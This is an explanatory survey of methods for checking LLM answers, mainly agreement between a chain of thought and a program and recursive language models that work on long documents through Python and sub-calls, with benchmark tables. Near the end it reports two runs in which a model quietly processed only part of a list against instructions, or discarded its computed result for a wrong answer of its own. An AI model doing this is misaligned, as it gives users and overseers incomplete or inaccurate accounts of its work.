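A combination that needs much less computation uses one model and no discussion. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) alternate between a chain of thought and a program, and stop when an answer from a chain matches one from a program or when one answer has built up a clear majority. They tested five models on five sets of mathematical and financial problems. The first chain and the first program agreed in 78.6% of cases, so two samples were enough. The method averaged 4.3 samples and 85.4% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a vote among 40 chains of thought.

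Agreement between a chain of thought and a program is evidence that their answer is correct, because the two tend to fail differently. A chain of thought may contain an arithmetic error such as 53 − 35 = 8, which Python won't make. A program may divide where it should take a remainder, an error that a chain of thought can avoid by working through the particular numbers. Stopping when two chains or two programs agreed was less accurate than stopping when a chain and a program agreed.

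Suppose each of two formats is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of problems and both are wrong on 4%. If two wrong answers match one time in ten, they give the same wrong answer on 0.4% of problems. When their answers match, the answer is correct 64 / 64.4 = 99.4% of the time.

Now suppose 10% of the problems have wording that leads both formats to the same wrong answer, while each format is still right 80% of the time overall. The two now agree on the right answer for 71.1% of problems and on a wrong one for 10.1%, so an agreed answer is correct only 87.6% of the time.

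Saparkhan and colleagues estimate how much a match is worth from 500 training problems. Their target is whether an answer is "safe," which means that it is correct or that the full set of 40 samples would also have given a wrong answer. For GPT-3.5, 84.0% of answers were safe, a chain and a program matched 52.7% of the time, and 99.6% of matching answers were safe. From these figures, Bayes' rule gives:

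```text
P(match | safe)     = 0.527 × 0.996 / 0.840 = 0.625
P(match | not safe) = 0.527 × 0.004 / 0.160 = 0.013
```

A match is therefore about 47 times as likely for a safe answer as for an unsafe one. That is a good reason to stop sampling, but "99.6% safe" doesn't mean 99.6% correct. On FinQA, the best combination of all 40 samples was right only 72.2% of the time, and on the remaining questions any wrong answer counts as safe.

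When a chain and a program agreed on a wrong answer, both had usually misunderstood the problem in the same way. One such mistake was confusing the year a business breaks even with the first year it comes out ahead. For example, if a stall costs $900 and earns $100 a year, both formats may correctly calculate 900 / 100 = 9 and give that as the answer, although the owner only breaks even after nine years and first comes out ahead in the tenth. Further samples usually repeated this kind of mistake.

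Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while random wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

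Voting can do worse than relying on the best model when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best of them.

Disagreement may be more useful than agreement for finding an ambiguous question. If a chain of reasoning in prose gives 200 items for Allan and a program gives 240, someone could compare the two and find the phrase with two meanings. Saparkhan and colleagues' method would instead keep sampling until a chain and a program matched, then return one number with no sign of the other reading.

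## Documents too long for the model to read at once

To write a faithful program, a model needs information about what the text contains. It can get this easily from a short word problem, but a longer text may not fit in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. GPT-5's context window holds 272,000 tokens, while a collection of 1,000 documents can contain 6 million or more.

Even when a text fits in the context window, the model may read it badly. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark. In one part, the model gets a long list of short items, such as general-knowledge questions, and might have to determine whether more of them are about people or places. Each item is easy to label, yet most models scored below 50% on texts of about 128,000 tokens. Adding the correct labels to the text raised scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so the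 models evidently had more trouble finding and counting items than labeling them.

Newer models may decline to answer. On lists of about 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right.

A program can search a text of any length for keywords. Suppose it looks for questions about people by searching for "who" in upper or lower case. It checks every line, but wrongly includes "What does WHO stand for?" and misses "Name the child left on a doorstep at the beginning of Gasoline Alley." More keywords would help, but nobody can write a complete list without knowing how the text is worded.

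### The document as a Python variable

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave the document in Python's memory and have the model work on it through code:

1. Software stores the document in a variable, `context`. It also provides a function, `llm_query`, that sends text to a language model and returns the reply.
2. The main model receives the question and a description of the variable, such as its length, but not the document itself.
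3. The model writes code that can search, split or print parts of the document. The code can also call `llm_query`, even thousands of times in a loop.
4. Python runs the code and keeps all the variables. The main model sees only the beginning of anything the code prints.
5. The model writes more code and repeats the process until it gives an answer or names the variable that holds one.

To count the questions about people, the model might write:

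```python
lines = context.splitlines()
people = 0
for i in range(0, len(lines), 100):
    batch = lines[i:i+100]
    reply = llm_query("For each question, write 'person' or 'other' "
                      "on its own line:\n" + "\n".join(batch))
    people += reply.splitlines().count("person")
print(people)
```

Each call handles at most 100 questions, and Python adds up the results. As in Chain of Code, the program leaves the judgments to a model, but here the main model doesn't have to read the whole text first.

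Limiting how much printed output the main model sees each turn keeps the document from filling its context window. If each turn adds at most 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's window has room for 136 turns. The final answer can also be longer than the model could write itself, because it can come directly from a variable.

Many other systems summarize as they go. They read until the window is nearly full, write a summary and continue from that, so a detail that seemed unimportant at the time may be lost. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how many people Dracula killed in Bram Stoker's novel. A ship's crew disappears one by one, but it becomes clear only later that Dracula was on board. By then, a summarizing system called MemAgent had dropped the deaths from its notes.

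A model can go back to the original text if the document is stored in a variable, but it must first detect that it needs to. *LCM* (2026) describes a compromise in which summaries include pointers to the passages they came from.

### What the GPT-5 results separate

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 as the main model and used the cheaper GPT-5-mini to answer the program's calls. The program can't call a model at depth 0 but can at depth 1. At greater depths, a called model can get its own Python environment and make further calls.

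| Method | Code repositories | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-5 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarizing as it goes | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code without model calls (depth 0) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code with model calls (depth 1) | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

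The first two tests mostly require finding the right passages. Plain GPT-5 scored zero on the 1,000 documents because they didn't fit in its context window. Putting the text in a variable produced most of the improvement on both tests, and model calls added only three or four points.

On OOLONG, whose texts fit in the model's context window, code alone scored lower than plain GPT-5. A program that can't call a model has to classify each line by keywords, unless the main model prints the lines and reads them itself. Letting the program call a model raised the score by 20 points, to 12 points above plain GPT-5. The test had only 50 questions, so that 12-point lead is about six questions.

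OOLONG-Pairs uses the same kind of list but asks for every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked a question about a place. The score combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are listed. Plain GPT-5 scored close to zero, even though the texts were only about 32,000 tokens long. On this task, code helped a great deal even without model calls, probably because a short loop can write out thousands of pairs.

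These results depend on the model. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model for programming, code alone beat the plain model on OOLONG (43.5 against 36.0). Adding model calls raised the score to 48.0 at depth 1, but it fell to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to frequent syntax errors, which the called models repeated.

The method costs little in most runs, but a few very expensive runs push up the average. On OOLONG, plain GPT-5 cost an average of $0.14 per question, with a standard deviation of $0.02, compared with $0.43 ± $0.85 at depth 1 and $1.10 ± $3.25 at depth 2. Across the tests, the median run at depth 1 was cheaper than the median run of the plain model. Calls can also save money. On the pairs, code alone cost $0.69 per question, compared with $0.33 at depth 1.

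### Why pairs are costly

A list of 1,000 entries contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If a model judged each pair in a separate call, running the calls one after another at one second each would take almost six days.

A program can solve OOLONG-Pairs tasks without having a model judge every pair. In one example, Qwen3-Coder had to find the pairs of users who had both asked a question about an abbreviation or an abstract concept. The text contained 787 questions, which would make 309,291 pairs. Qwen3-Coder's program called a model to label the questions in batches of about 100, selected the 131 users who qualified, and paired them in Python, which gives 8,515 pairs. The number of judgments grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the number of pairs in the answer grows much faster.

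Labeling mistakes multiply in the same way. If the program misses 13 of the 131 users (about 10%), the list shrinks to 6,903 pairs and omits 19% of the correct ones.

Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More Free Lunch* that finding every contradiction among 100 documents can take 4,950 comparisons, because labelling each document separately doesn't show which others it contradicts. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 22 kinds of task and lengthened the texts from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. Average scores fell by 13% on tasks where the work grows in proportion to the text's length, and by 40% on tasks where it grows faster.

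### Do the model calls help?

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple repeated three of the GPT-5 tests in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026). They got different results for the effect of the calls:

| Test | Original, code alone | Original, with calls | Repeat, code alone | Repeat, with calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | 58.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| 1,000 documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 86.0 |
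| OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 53.0 |

In the repeat, calls lowered accuracy on the first two tests, and the gain on OOLONG was 2.5 points instead of 20. Alizadeh and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, which may explain part of the difference. Chance may also explain some of it, because there were so few questions.

They propose choosing among several programs. Their method, self-reflective program search, runs eight for each question and keeps those that reach the most common answer. To choose among these, it uses the model's stated confidence at each step and the length of its reasoning:

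```text
score = (sum of ln(confidence at each step)) × (tokens used)
```

The score is never positive, and the method picks the program whose score is closest to zero. For example, a program with three steps, each at 90% confidence, and 2,000 tokens scores about −632. One with five steps, each at 80% confidence, and 4,000 tokens scores about −4,463, so the method picks the first.

But all the programs it chooses among have the same answer, so under this formula confidence and length can matter only when answers tie. Alizadeh and colleagues nevertheless report that combining all three signals works better than any one alone. Either ties were common or their software grouped the answers differently. Much of the gain may come from self-consistency, the vote among several attempts.

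With GPT-5, the method scored higher without model calls than with them on code repositories (74.1 versus 68.9) and the 1,000 documents (94.6 versus 92.4), but lower on OOLONG (60.7 versus 65.5). Running the eight programs in parallel takes little extra time, but it requires far more computation than running one.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main reason for the original method's success. Their results support this for tasks that involve finding passages, but on OOLONG, recursive calls raised scores in all four of their comparisons, by 2.5 to 6.6 points. They found that the original method often did worse than the plain model on texts under 131,000 tokens.

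In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested two other models on 20 questions per condition, using OOLONG texts of up to about 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on its own, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.0 on its own, 42.1 at depth 1 and 33.7 at depth 2. The zero is misleading because the model had found answers but hadn't written them in the required format.

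Without Python, both models found a single hidden phrase every time. At depth 2, DeepSeek succeeded only 70% of the time, and its average time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. When asked for "magic numbers" in a text, it once listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of the ones in the document.

Delegating to agents may work better than delegating to single model calls. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) had GPT-5 write scripts that start many agents, each with its own files and tools. This system scored 81.4% on 199 OOLONG questions. In earlier tests with GPT-5, a coding agent scored 71.8%, a recursive language model 64.4% and the plain model 59.2%. The comparison with the recursive model is uncertain because Lumer and Paul describe it as unable to run code, which doesn't match Zhang and colleagues' design. Lumer and Paul's system scored at least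 86% on texts of up to 64,000 tokens, but between 53% and 80% on longer ones.

### Training a model to divide up the text

By November 2026, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also let models start other agents from code. That month, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested the idea on eight benchmarks with a newer open model, Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows five of them and the average for all eight:

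| Test | Plain model | Code alone | Code with calls | With calls, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of role-playing games (OOLONG-real) | 20.7 | 20.6 | 33.3 | 43.2 |
| Comparing and grouping documents (CTC-Bench) | 7.9 | 12.4 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| Real-estate documents (CorpusQA) | 28.2 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 61.6 |
| Searching a large collection (BrowseComp-Plus) | 0.0 | 34.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
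| ExpertLongBench | 58.2 | 29.8 | 53.1 | 71.2 |
| Average of all eight | 30.5 | 36.5 | 46.1 | 58.5 |

Calls helped considerably on average, but not on the real-estate documents. On ExpertLongBench, which has the shortest texts at about 31,000 tokens, the plain model did better before training but not after. The version without calls also received its printed output in full, which could fill its context window, so calls may not explain the whole difference.

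The role-playing transcripts are a harder test than the lists because they don't divide neatly into items. Players may discuss one spell for many turns or later revise what happened. Bertsch and colleagues had found that GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower on these transcripts when it used a simple agent with search and code than when it read them directly. The gain from 20.6 to 33.3 suggests that model calls can help even with such text.

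A weaker model, Qwen3-30B, averaged 22.6 on its own and 15.3 with code and calls. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B made at least one call in 43.2% of its runs. Training on examples of how to divide a task raised that share to 97.4% and cut the average number of turns from 18.4 to 6.5. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab built these examples to suit the eight benchmarks, though with different texts, so the average of 58.5 doesn't show how the model would do on an unfamiliar kind of task.

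In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen3-30B on short texts and tested it on texts 2 to 64 times as long. When it could use code and call models on passages of the text, its scores on the long texts closely followed its scores on the short ones. They attribute this to longer texts leading to more calls, while each called model still gets a short passage of a familiar kind.

Greater depth also seems to require training. Given four tasks to solve in a row, the trained Qwen3.8-27B completed all four 55.2% of the time. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this rate to 47.2%, but training the model to do so raised the rate to 77.5%.

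### What a saved run lets others check

A saved run contains the code, the text sent in each call to a model and the replies. Anyone with this record can see which passages a model received and how Python combined the results. They can also rerun the Python part with the saved replies, as with Chain of Code.

The log can reveal gaps that aren't visible in the answer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-Coder had to determine which of two kinds of question was more common in a list of 3,182. It was instructed not to estimate, but the loop that produced its final count stopped after 1,000 questions. The answer was correct, so checking only the answer would have missed this.

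A program can also check its own coverage. In the example that counts questions about people, a called model might return 99 labels for 100 questions, and Python would count them without complaint. One more line inside the loop would catch this:

```python
assert len(reply.splitlines()) == len(batch)
```

This confirms that there are enough labels, but not that they are correct or in the right order. A person could estimate how many are wrong by checking a random sample. If 5 out of 100 sampled labels are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 11%.

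It is also worth checking that the answer came from the program. In the example with 131 users, Qwen3-Coder stored its list of pairs in a variable, then repeated the work five times. It then wrote its own, incorrect answer instead of using the variable.

It is harder to tell whether the program overlooked a relevant passage. In another example, GPT-5 had to find the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival in the Philippines from 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. It searched for words from the question and for likely names that the question didn't mention, such as "Dinengdeng Festival." One search found an article, GPT-5 called a model to read it, and the answer was correct. The run cost about eight cents. The log shows the keywords and the article, but not whether a document that no model read would have contradicted the article.

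Even if a system opens every passage, it can miss facts that depend on combining them when each model call receives only one. In *Dracula*, a newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm, and the ship's log ends with the captain planning to tie his hands to the wheel. A reader needs both passages to identify the corpse as the captain. Theologitis and colleagues tried nine existing systems on the novel, including a recursive language model and Claude Code, and none accounted for the deaths on the ship.

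Their own system, R3Con, found all 13 victims. It has the model summarize each document twice, and the second time it also gives the model the first summaries of all the other documents. It then organizes the information into a table or other structure that a coding agent can search. On two benchmarks of questions about large document collections, R3Con beat the best of the nine by 19.9 and 8.4 points. A called model can therefore recognize a connection between documents if the first summaries include the details that link them.
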